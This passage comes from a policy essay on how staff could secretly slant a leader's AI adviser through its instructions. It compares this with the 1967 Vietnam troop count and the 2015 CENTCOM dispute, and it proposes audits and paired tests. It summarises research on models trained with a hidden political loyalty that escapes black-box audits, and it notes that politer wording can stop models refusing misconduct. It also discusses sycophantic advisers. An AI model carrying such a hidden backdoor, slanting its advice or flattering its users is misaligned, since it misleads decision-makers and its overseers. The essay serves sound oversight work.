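| The enemy has 431,000 to 491,000 people. The military force accounts for 221,000 to 281,000, political cadre for 90,000 and militia for about 120,000. | The enemy has 311,000 to 371,000 people. The military force accounts for 221,000 to 281,000 and political cadre for 90,000. |

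The right-hand column is consistent with the agencies' figures, except that it uses "enemy" in a narrower sense. The answer omits 120,000 people and gives no sign that they exist. Johnson would not learn from it that these people inflicted casualties on allied troops, or that some captured documents gave an even higher number.

The real estimate also omitted the number, but it gave readers more information. It listed the self-defense forces as part of the enemy's organization. Well after the opening conclusions, the CIA text also acknowledged that earlier estimates had undercounted every part except the regular troops. An internal CIA paper, *The 'Order of Battle' Problem*, listed rival totals from 307,477 to as many as 600,000, and a note under the figures recorded an agreement to give no number for self-defense forces. A three-sentence answer from an AI adviser has no later pages or notes.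 A careful model might add that it had excluded the militia, which would remove most of the harm, but the aide's instruction doesn't require this.

One line would not have satisfied Westmoreland, because even the low end of the new range is 11,000 above his ceiling of 300,000. The aide would need another line to exclude the political cadre, which would lower the range to between 221,000 and 281,000. There would be a respectable reason for that line too, since the cadre's work was not primarily military.

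The instruction would also affect answers to questions that never mention the militia. Suppose the enemy loses 90,000 people a year, including militia (an invented figure). That is about 20 percent of the midpoint of the full range, but 26 percent of the midpoint when the militia are left out. To Johnson, the enemy would seem to be wearing out faster, though nothing had changed on the battlefield. If he had asked about enemy strength in July and again in September, he would also see an apparent fall of 120,000.

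Similarly, in 1967 the estimate based the enemy's daily supply needs on regular and service troops only. Adams objected that guerrillas, cadre and laborers ate as much as soldiers, and that the calculation might have left out more than 100,000 of these people. Food made up 80 percent of those supplies.

The militia figure might have been too high. In *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong* (War on the Rocks, 2015), the intelligence scholar Mark Stout wrote that local Viet Cong officials may have inflated their numbers to convince superiors that recruitment was on target. If so, the aide's total could be closer to the truth than the agencies'. Stout thought that being right for the wrong reason did not excuse the command in 1967, and it does not excuse the aide either. He removed the evidence on the militia without weighing it, which kept the president from weighing it too.

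### Would the distortion be faster?

Changing an AI adviser's instructions is much faster and can take only one editor. At least eight people had to impose, defend or accept the 1967 figures: Westmoreland, Abrams, Komer, Hawkins, Carver, Helms, Abbot Smith and Colonel Daniel Graham, who led the command's estimates team and later sat on Team B. Suppose each had a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would refuse is then 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single editor. The real chances were neither equal nor independent, since a commander's displeasure affects everyone under him, but each additional person was still someone who might object.

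When people slant intelligence, they also tend to do it in steps that others can see. Adams traced the estimate of service troops through four drafts, in which it fell from a range of 75,000 to 100,000 to "at least" 35,000 to 40,000. The fourth draft added that the number "could be considerably higher," but someone later deleted those words. An aide working alone on an AI adviser's system prompt could make a change that large in one edit.

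Some of the historical cases also moved quickly, though. According to Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big*, Kent's office began its pessimistic Vietnam estimate in October 1962 but took only seven weeks to reverse it after McCone's rebuke. The general in Baghdad deleted Curlee's graph in seconds, but he changed only one briefing. An edited system prompt affects every relevant answer until someone restores the old wording. The difference in reach between AI advisers and the historical cases is therefore larger and more consistent than the difference in speed.

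The influence of a slanted AI adviser depends partly on whether anyone reviews its output before a decision is made. An essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, observes that an analyst may receive a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment and managers to approve. If an AI adviser only supplies drafts to that process, reviewers see its output before the decision-maker does, and some of them may catch the slant. But the essay also anticipates a commander or ambassador questioning an AI system directly in the half hour before a meeting, when nobody else would check the answers before the official acted on them.

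Staff can also quickly undo a change to software. xAI removed its February rule about sources in about a day, whereas the CIA's weapons center was slow to correct its work after the agency withdrew Curveball's reports. But removing the rule does not correct the answers that people have already read and acted on.

The claim that AI would speed up distortion is strongest for advisers that leaders consult directly. How often leaders do this, and on what questions, is mostly unknown. If nearly all AI output still passes through several analysts, a one-minute edit to the AI saves an aide only the time it would have taken to persuade the first analyst.

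### The Central Command investigation

A 2015 dispute at US Central Command shows how hard it is to prove that people have slanted intelligence. The command began bombing the Islamic State in August 2014. In May 2015, an analyst at the command complained that senior intelligence officials were imposing a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces were doing well and the Islamic State was struggling. He alleged that they did this through many daily edits, some of them tiny. A second analyst made similar charges.

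The investigation took 16 months and involved more than 30 investigators, auditors, statisticians and other staff. They interviewed 120 witnesses and collected over 17 million files, about 2 million of them emails. In *Department of Defense Office of Inspector General Report of Investigation on Allegations*, acting inspector general Glenn Fine (2017) told Congress that it was among the most extensive investigations in his office's history.

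The team also compared early and final versions of a random sample of 140 intelligence papers. This was about as close to a paired test as human editing allows. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) gives these results:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers with both an initial and a final version | 137 |
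| Papers in which edits changed the tone of a passage | 32 |
| Edits that made the Islamic State look weaker | 30 |
| Edits that made the Islamic State look stronger | 15 |
| Edits that made Iraqi forces look stronger | 7 |
| Edits that made Iraqi forces look weaker | 8 |
| Papers where investigators could tell who, or what level, changed the tone | 9 of 32 |
| Papers where they could tell why | 1 of 32 |

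The investigators did not find the two-to-one split in the 45 edits on the Islamic State statistically significant. If each edit were an independent coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time. But the edits were not independent, because one editor working on one paper might make several in a row. When the investigators judged the tone of whole papers, they found the opposite pattern, with nine becoming more positive about the Islamic State's success and five more negative.

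Some changes were easy to recognize. An editor replaced "flee" with "leave" and "slow progress" with "deliberate progress." In another draft, Iraqi forces "had lost control" of a city, but in the final version they had ceded the damaged center and repositioned nearby. Some witnesses saw such edits as an effort to hide bad news, and others saw a preference for unemotional military terms. Investigators found no written list of banned words. Editors often worked at night, when the drafters were off shift, and seldom explained their changes.

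Memories were no more reliable than the files. The officer in charge of the analysts' center said he had told the intelligence director, Major General Steven Grove, eight or ten times that analysts believed their leaders were imposing a narrative, but Grove remembered only one such conversation.

The Inspector General concluded that there was no systematic or intentional distortion. Yet almost half of the interviewed analysts who gave an opinion believed that someone was skewing the intelligence. In a 2015 survey, 45 of 119 respondents reported an attempt to distort or suppress analysis in the face of persuasive evidence. That survey question was narrower than the one behind The Intercept's figure of over 65 percent.

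Five months before that report, the House Joint Task Force (2016) had reached a harsher verdict. Its three members, all Republicans investigating a Democratic administration, found the command's papers "consistently more optimistic" than its senior analysts' own judgments. Witnesses could not recall leaders ever using reports from troops in the field to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Mike Pompeo, one of the three, said the command's intelligence leaders had "manipulated" its work, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Congressional Task Force on CENTCOM Releases Initial Report* (2016).

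The task force had much less evidence. It interviewed about ten people in depth and received only some of the papers it requested. But the two inquiries conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because both heard that the command leaned toward optimism. Some officials outside the command told the Inspector General that the command's papers were more optimistic than their own, though none called them unreasonable. The inquiries disagreed about whether anyone had pushed the command toward optimism.

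When the allegations became public, Rovner, in *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?*, suggested an innocent explanation, that the two sides might be measuring different things. A command that counted dead fighters could honestly report success even if analysts saw failure because little territory had been recaptured. He also saw little sign of the intense domestic opposition that usually leads a White House to apply pressure.

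Comparing first drafts with final versions could not detect self-censorship, no matter how many investigators worked on it. The Inspector General believed that some analysts had never submitted assessments that they thought would conflict with their leaders' narrative, so there was no first draft to compare.

### Would the distortion be less visible?

An aide's changes to an AI adviser would probably be harder to notice than the edits at Central Command. The analysts there complained because they had written the first drafts and could see what had changed when the papers came out. An AI adviser's answer has no human author who could notice a change, and the minister sees only one version of it.

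Once someone suspects an edit, an AI adviser is much easier to investigate than a human one, because examiners can rerun it under different conditions. The Inspector General could not ask Central Command's analysts to write their papers again under a different boss. An examiner could give an AI adviser the 1967 files a hundred times with the militia line and a hundred times without it, and the missing 120,000 would be obvious. The examiner could also test for the equivalent of self-censorship by removing a stored note about the minister's policy and running the questions again to see whether the note had softened the answers.

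These advantages depend on what records the office has kept, and basic logs in the commercial version of the Pentagon's tool omit the wording of an edit. The examiner also needs the same model and the same documents, and companies regularly retire models. Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, wrote in a CIA journal in June 2026 that current analytic methods do not yet provide a way to audit AI's influence on a judgment. Her main concern was honest analysts who let an AI frame a problem for them, an influence that is harder to trace than an instruction.

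Even a complete log would record what someone changed but not why. At Central Command, Grove's deputy, Gregory Ryckman, was editing a slide about an Iraqi unit when he wrote that analysts should "NEVER include a comment" on such actions unless the forward headquarters confirmed it. He later softened "never" to "very seldom." Investigators had the exact words of his note, which reads much like a line in a system prompt, and still saw caution and poor communication rather than an intent to distort. The aide's line about the militia would be just as ambiguous, because a staff officer who wanted only a count of combat troops might have written the same thing.

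An examiner can measure the effect of tailoring an AI adviser without knowing what the aide intended. At Central Command, arguments about intent and effect became hard to separate because nobody could say what the papers would have looked like without the disputed managers. A leader may see no sign that an AI adviser has been tailored, while an investigator with full records may see more than anyone investigating human analysts could. Which of these matters more depends on whether anyone outside the aide's office keeps those records and has a reason to look.

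### Leaders who want agreement can already get it

A president can appoint loyalists or ignore estimates. Rovner notes that senior officials bring their own informal networks of advisers into office and can rely on them if they dislike what the agencies write. An agreeable AI adviser might add little to these options.

That is a good argument about a leader who knows he is choosing agreement, but it does not cover one whose staff keep him from getting the frank answer he wants, perhaps because they favor a policy he has not settled on. People also discount praise from a known loyalist, which a leader cannot do with a persona he has never heard of. Besides politicization and neglect, Rovner describes a failure he calls "excessive harmony," in which leaders and intelligence officials stop challenging each other and come to share blind spots. An AI adviser that always agrees could produce this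 even if no one planned it.

Rovner's oversell model also partly supports the objection. A chatbot's agreement lacks the authority of secret intelligence, so a president seeking public support for a war would gain less from slanting his AI adviser than from slanting an intelligence estimate. The greater risk is that a slanted adviser would distort private deliberation.

How much a slanted answer matters then depends largely on when leaders consult these systems. It could matter a great deal if they are still undecided, but if they have already committed themselves, a franker adviser might change nothing, as Pillar argues about the Iraq estimate. The few published examples, such as the British technology secretary's ChatGPT history, provide too little evidence to show when leaders usually ask.

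### Advice has to suit its reader

Defenders of tailoring can point out that every good briefer adapts to the person being briefed. Central Command's leaders made this argument, and the Inspector General largely accepted it. General Lloyd Austin, the commander, wanted a shorter daily intelligence summary than the 10 to 15 pages he was getting. One of the analysts who complained saw the shorter format as a way to control the message. Investigators thought the change was a reasonable management decision that the leaders had explained badly.

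The shorter format left things out. According to one complaint, the summary described an Islamic State attack on the Al Asad air base as unsuccessful without mentioning that the attackers had broken through the perimeter before they died. The Inspector General did not consider the omission a distortion, because Austin had received the full facts in other papers and emails.

An AI adviser's user may have no such second account. If a minister reads only a 150-word answer about an attack, an omission that was harmless in Austin's summary could leave him with the wrong idea of what happened. An examiner can therefore settle a dispute over a particular instruction by checking whether the leader asked for the adaptation or at least knows about it, and whether the missing information reaches him some other way. The militia line fails both tests unless Johnson also reads the agencies' draft.

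### A model has no career to protect

Fear caused much of the distortion in the human cases. Ford reports that Graham later told George Allen that "of course" he had not believed the 300,000 figure in 1967, and had defended it because it was the command's position. Analysts at Central Command held back assessments they expected their leaders to reject. A model has no promotion or security clearance to lose, and it will not write more vaguely because a colleague lost his job. A government that wanted advice unaffected by fear of retaliation might reasonably see this as an improvement.

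But careers and reputations also gave people reasons to resist. Allen thought about resigning in 1967. Two analysts at Central Command risked their standing to file complaints, and without them there would have been no investigation. An AI adviser that follows a slanted instruction will normally keep following it. Some models refuse requests they recognize as misconduct, but the experiment with coding agents showed that politer wording can prevent these refusals.

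Sycophancy can make an AI adviser lean toward the leader's views even without fear of punishment. The aide who writes its instructions can still be pressured through his career. He probably works closer to the leader than an analyst does, and the analytic standards that protect analysts from political pressure do not apply to him. Replacing analysts with an AI adviser may therefore move the pressure from a group with some protection to one person with almost none.

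Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often models resist compared with people. Nobody knows how many analysts gave way quietly, so the historical record can't show how often they resisted. A fair test would give analysts and models the same evidence and the same slanted instruction, then count how many in each group refused or warned the reader. The experiments described earlier tested only models.

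## Which safeguards from intelligence reform could be applied to AI advisers

Intelligence agencies designed their safeguards for human analysts. Several have close counterparts for an AI adviser tailored by a leader's staff, and some would be easier to apply to software than to people. None would work if the aide who tailors the adviser also ran the safeguard.

| Protection for human analysis | Counterpart for an AI adviser | Who could run it |
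|---|---|---|
| Source descriptions | A list of sources used and excluded, shown with each answer | The department's system administrators |
| Recorded dissent | An unmodified adviser's answer beside the tailored one | The same administrators |
| Ombudsman | An outside reader of changes to the instructions | An inspector general's office |
| Competing teams | Several models with different instructions | An analytic office outside the leader's staff |

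### Sources shown with each answer

ICD 206, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to cite and describe their sources. Federal News Network reported that a December 2024 standard extended the citation rules to AI-powered services. According to Pangea Research, analysts must now cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed.

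An AI adviser could automatically attach a list of its sources to every answer. But ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers the sources analysts used, not those they left out. It forbids optional citations that only show how widely the analysts searched. This keeps endnotes short, and other agencies that review the paper may notice a missing report, but no other agency reviews an AI adviser's answer before the leader reads it.

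The list would therefore also have to show exclusions. A full list of exclusions could include thousands of outdated or irrelevant documents, making an important omission easy to miss. Administrators could instead define a standard collection for the whole department and show the leader only how his adviser's sources differ from it. They would also have to report sources that staff had ranked so low that the model never received them.

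ICD 206 requires an analyst who cites a short-lived source, such as a chat session, to make sure the agency keeps a record of it for at least a year. A similar rule could preserve the instructions and documents behind each AI answer, but a year would be too short. Many of the cables about the 1967 troop count became public at a trial that began 17 years later.

### A baseline answer beside the tailored one

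In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's doubts that Iraq was seeking uranium appeared about 60 pages away from the claim itself. An AI adviser could show disagreement next to its answer. Whenever a leader asked a question, the system would also send it to a copy of the adviser that used the department's standard instructions and sources, then display both answers.

A model's answers vary by chance, however, so a single pair of answers could mislead the leader. If the two versions kept disagreeing only by chance, he would learn to ignore the second. On important questions, the system could run each version many times and report how often each reached a given conclusion.

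A baseline answer also carries less authority than a real dissent. The Energy Department's experts disputed the theory about Iraq's aluminum tubes because they understood centrifuges. The baseline reflects a company's training and a department's default settings, not the judgment of someone who examined the case and decided to disagree. If it differs from the tailored answer, the leader has a reason to ask questions but should not assume the baseline is right.

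The display would not help if an aide printed only the tailored answer and put it in the leader's folder. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2025 directive known as ICD 505, requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the intelligence they receive. Agencies can do this with a watermark, for example, and the directive allows exceptions for security. A label for a tailored adviser should also identify which version of its instructions the adviser was using.

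ICD 203's rule about changed judgments applies even to daily crisis reports, according to ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Based on that rule, an AI adviser could also display the date on which staff last changed its instructions. In the hypothetical example about the militia, seeing that date would have given President Johnson reason to suspect that the enemy's apparent loss of 120,000 people was not real.

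### A reader for changes to the instructions

ODNI's ombudsman relies largely on complaints from analysts, and analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first. An edited AI adviser has no author who could complain about the edits, so the outside reader would have to examine changes without waiting to be asked.

Whenever anyone edited the system prompt, persona, source list or stored memory, the software would record the old and new wording, the editor, the time, the stated reason and the model version. This has to be automatic, because xAI left out some of Grok's prompts when it posted them by hand. DiResta also recommended audit trails for a model's outputs, which would let a reader connect an edit to the answers it affected.

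A department could register only the agents that advise senior officials, since nobody could read every change to 100,000 Pentagon agents. If there were 200 such agents and staff edited each one twice a month, a reviewer would receive about 20 changes per working day. Most would concern format, so the reviewer could concentrate on edits that define a term, exclude a source, assign a viewpoint or require more proof for one conclusion than for another.

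ICD 505 provides some of the necessary safeguards by requiring intelligence agencies to list their AI models in a central registry, audit their AI systems periodically and set up ways to report misuse. But the agencies audit themselves, and the registry would not reveal a change to one agent's prompt because thousands of agents can run on a single registered model.

An outside reader who reports to the leader's allies may not be independent. ICD 203 describes the ombudsman as independent but has him report to one of the director's deputies. Curlee calls this "a complaint box held by the perpetrator." She wants the ombudsman to report directly to the congressional oversight committees and to be removable only after written notice. Inspectors general already report to both Congress and their agencies, which makes them better candidates to run the review. But the intelligence community's inspector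 general would have no authority over a president's personal staff.

Even an honest reader could approve a harmful edit, because an instruction like "Leave out part-time militia" looks like a sensible definition until someone measures how it changes the answers.

### The paired test, step by step

Suppose an aide adds a line to a president's AI adviser: "Captured documents tend to exaggerate, so give them little weight." The president then asks how large the enemy's forces are. An examiner could test the line's effect as follows:

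1. Make two copies of the adviser that are identical except that the baseline lacks the new line. Use the same model version, documents and settings for both.
2. Decide in advance what to count, in this case whether the adviser's best estimate is above 300,000.
3. Ask each copy the question 100 times, starting a new conversation each time.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which copy produced which answer record the results.
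5. Compare the two shares and calculate how much the difference could vary by chance.

In this invented example, the baseline puts enemy strength above 300,000 in 80 of 100 runs, while the tailored version does so in 35. The gap is 45 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would typically vary if the examiner repeated the whole test, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.062

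or about 6 points. The gap is roughly seven times as large as its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely cause. A 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 33 to 57 points.

With only 10 runs of each copy, the standard error would be about 20 points, and the same gap would be much weaker evidence. Subtle edits take more runs to detect. If the share fell from 80 to 70 percent, 100 runs of each copy would not be enough to rule out chance, but 400 probably would be.

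### What the paired test misses

The test shows whether an edit changed the answers, but not which answers are right. If the enemy really had 250,000 people, the aide's line would have made the adviser more accurate. The baseline may also be biased. If the department's standard collection left out the militia, both copies would make the same mistake and the test would find no difference. Examiners can check the baseline with invented records for which they know the correct answer, as Allen and Peterson did with their hospital merger.

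An examiner who runs one question a hundred times also learns nothing about other questions. Suppose an instruction affects only one topic in 50. An examiner who tests 20 random topics has about a 67 percent chance of missing it, and one who tests 100 still has about a 13 percent chance. An examiner who has read the edit in the change log knows which topic to test, which makes the paired test much more useful. Testing many topics also creates false alarms. Under the usual 5 percent threshold, 50 harmless comparisons would produce two or three by chance, and the examiner would have to repeat those tests.

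Legitimate changes can alter answers as much as slanted ones. Staff might add a report that several enemy units have disbanded, or the president might ask for a count of combat troops only. If staff made several changes at once, the examiner can test them one at a time, as xAI's engineers did after Grok praised Hitler. Someone who knows the subject must then decide whether each change was justified. In the example, that person would have to know whether captured documents do exaggerate.

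### Several advisers with different instructions

A government that used competing AI advisers could avoid Team B's main flaw by giving them the same files and equally demanding questions. One adviser might argue that an adversary wants military superiority, and another that it wants security. Each would also have to name the strongest evidence against its own case. An office outside the leader's staff should write both advisers' instructions, because an aide who favored one side could write weaker instructions for the other.

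Using models from several companies would reduce the risk of a shared mistake but not remove it. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4 percent. If they learned the same errors from similar training text, both could be wrong on as many as 20 percent, and the second model's agreement would add no evidence that the first is right. Two models that search the same narrow source list will also miss the same documents.

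The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told national security agencies to prepare for rapid access to advanced models from several companies. This was meant to give staff the best models and avoid dependence on one supplier. It would also make it easier to compare the models' advice, though a leader could still read only the advice he agreed with.

### Checking answers against ICD 203

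*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) works out what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of ICD 203's nine rules of method. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard. The first rule is to separate evidence from judgments. In his example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy run red lights, drive the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. The tool should report those facts before it calls the driving evasive, and cite a source for why such driving suggests that the suspect was trying to lose the team. The second rule is to consider alternatives, so the tool should offer another plausible explanation and identify that explanation's weaknesses.

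Verifying that a system does this reliably is harder. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence office asked how to check a language model's objectivity, political independence and use of sources, given that models can invent sources and give different answers to identical inputs. The project description reports no results. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a July 2026 survey of research, found no paper in which a model fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which includes traceable claims, well-calibrated confidence, openly stated disagreements between sources and review by an analyst. Published tests lag behind the newest models, so this finding may partly reflect a lack of recent tests rather than the limits of the models.

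An automated checker could also approve a slanted answer. The hypothetical total that leaves out the militia could still cite real documents and use the approved words for likelihood. ICD 203 requires analysts to acknowledge important contrary information, but a checker limited to the adviser's source list would miss any that the list left out. The checker therefore needs its own access to a wider set of documents, and changes to its instructions need to be logged in the same way as changes to the adviser's.

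Applying the standards well may not be enough either. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind ICD 203: that reviewers can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces more accurate judgments. An automated checker might improve consistency without making the other two assumptions any more likely to hold. The essay in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards should cover prompts and the choice of model, but it warns that tradecraft can become a bureaucratic performance.

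### Changes made in training

A prompt log cannot reveal a preference that someone has trained into the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how hard such a preference is to find. They trained three sizes of an open model to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models were meant to encourage harmful action, including political violence, when a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, and to behave normally otherwise. Most of the roughly 60,000 training conversations were synthetic examples of when to show the loyalty and when not to.

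After training, the models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of conversations that met the conditions, compared with at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations without the trigger and at most 1 percent of those about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through conversation, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer. All five failed every time when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew the trigger. When the auditor did know the politician, the best technique worked in 17 percent of attempts on one of the three models. An automated auditing agent that held longer conversations did little better.

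Checking the training data was more effective. Another AI model rated samples of the conversations for suspicious content and found planted examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, although its precision fell as that share shrank. Lamerton and Roger also cite earlier work in which auditors identified planted objectives by examining a model's internal workings, while direct questioning failed.

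The detection experiments used fairly small models and an extreme behavior, so their detection rates may not apply to a large commercial model with a mild political slant. But the results are a good reason to log training data as well as prompts, and to keep the previous version of a model as a baseline. The 2026 White House memorandum directs agencies to prevent companies from materially modifying military and intelligence AI without government approval. It also lets agencies customize models themselves. It bans using AI to "embed ideological bias" and orders officials to develop standard testing methods, but does not explain how to detect such bias.

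### Secret networks and personal accounts

People noticed Grok's problems because millions could see its answers. On a secret network, everyone who reads a log or runs a paired test needs a security clearance, and very few people have access to the most restricted programs. The public would learn even less, because officials would probably remove an AI adviser's prompts and source list before releasing its work, as they remove information about sources from intelligence papers under ICD 206.

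For each set of instructions, an agency could still publish a digital fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the text. Even a one-word change would produce a different code. The public could not recover the instructions from the code, but a cleared investigator could later use it to check whether the agency had altered the text in its files.

Personal accounts are harder to cover. ICD 505 mostly exempts free public AI tools that intelligence agencies have not modified. If an aide added standing instructions to an official's free account, the exemption might no longer apply, but the agency would probably never know about the instructions. The directive does not cover White House staff who work outside the intelligence agencies.

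An official can partly protect himself by reading any instructions and stored notes in his account's settings. He can also ask an important question from a new account. But that would not reveal changes the company made. He should never enter secrets into either account.

It is also unclear how much of ICD 505 still applies. The directive relied on a 2024 memorandum from President Biden for its risk rules, and the 2026 White House memorandum rescinded that document along with "associated guidance."

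### Putting the standards into law

A Director of National Intelligence can change ICD 203, but the intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would put the directive into law for papers that draw on every kind of source, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill would also have the intelligence community's chief AI officer review how agencies label AI-generated intelligence, and would require reports to Congress before agencies deploy AI for novel uses.

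The House Intelligence Committee's version of the bill would make chief AI officer a permanent position in law. In July, Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone held the job. The bill would also give the intelligence community's inspector general law enforcement powers. The inspector general, Christopher Fox, argued that an office with such powers could have preserved evidence and protected whistleblowers in earlier scandals.

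A narrower proposal shows that a safeguard's wording matters. In February 2026, Representative Seth Magaziner introduced a bill to create an ombudsman for the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence work. The ombudsman would take confidential complaints about politicization and report to Congress every year, according to Congress.wiki. But the Ombuds Blog (2026) says the bill does not expressly make the office independent.

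Writing ICD 203 into law would stop a director from quietly weakening it and would give Congress firmer grounds to demand explanations. It would do little about vague terms such as objectivity, which CIA director John Ratcliffe cited when he withdrew reports in 2026. It would also not cover most staff-tailored advisers, because an AI's answer to a minister is not an intelligence paper. Curlee's proposed law would preserve dissents, so that directors could overrule analysts "but not in the dark." An equivalent rule for AI advisers would let staff tailor them freely as long as the system kept the exact wording of every change in a record that staff could not delete.

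The U.S. Congress (2025) has already required an annual survey of analytic objectivity across the intelligence agencies. The survey could ask employees whether anyone had pressured them to change an AI system's instructions to favor a conclusion, which would be an easy way to learn whether the problem exists.

### A leader who controls the overseers

No procedure can force a leader to want honest advice, and the leader may control the people who enforce the rules. Collins's analysts followed their standards in 2025, but Collins still lost his job. Inspectors general have more protection than an ombudsman, but a president can remove them after giving Congress notice and reasons. Curlee concedes that people are right to doubt whether any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law, and she aims only to make such attacks harder.

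This objection is strongest when the leader himself wants a flattering adviser. Logs and baselines would not change his mind, though they might help Congress or a court later if someone outside his control kept copies. It is much weaker when his staff have slanted the adviser without telling him. He then has a good reason to have another office keep the logs and test his adviser, and he has the authority to order this without a new law.

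Safeguards could also make matters worse. A leader might trust an adviser too much because it had passed a test that didn't cover the relevant question. If every edit to the adviser needed approval, busy aides might move their work to personal accounts, where reviewers couldn't see it. Automatic logging, with outside review of only the riskiest changes, would give them less reason to do so.
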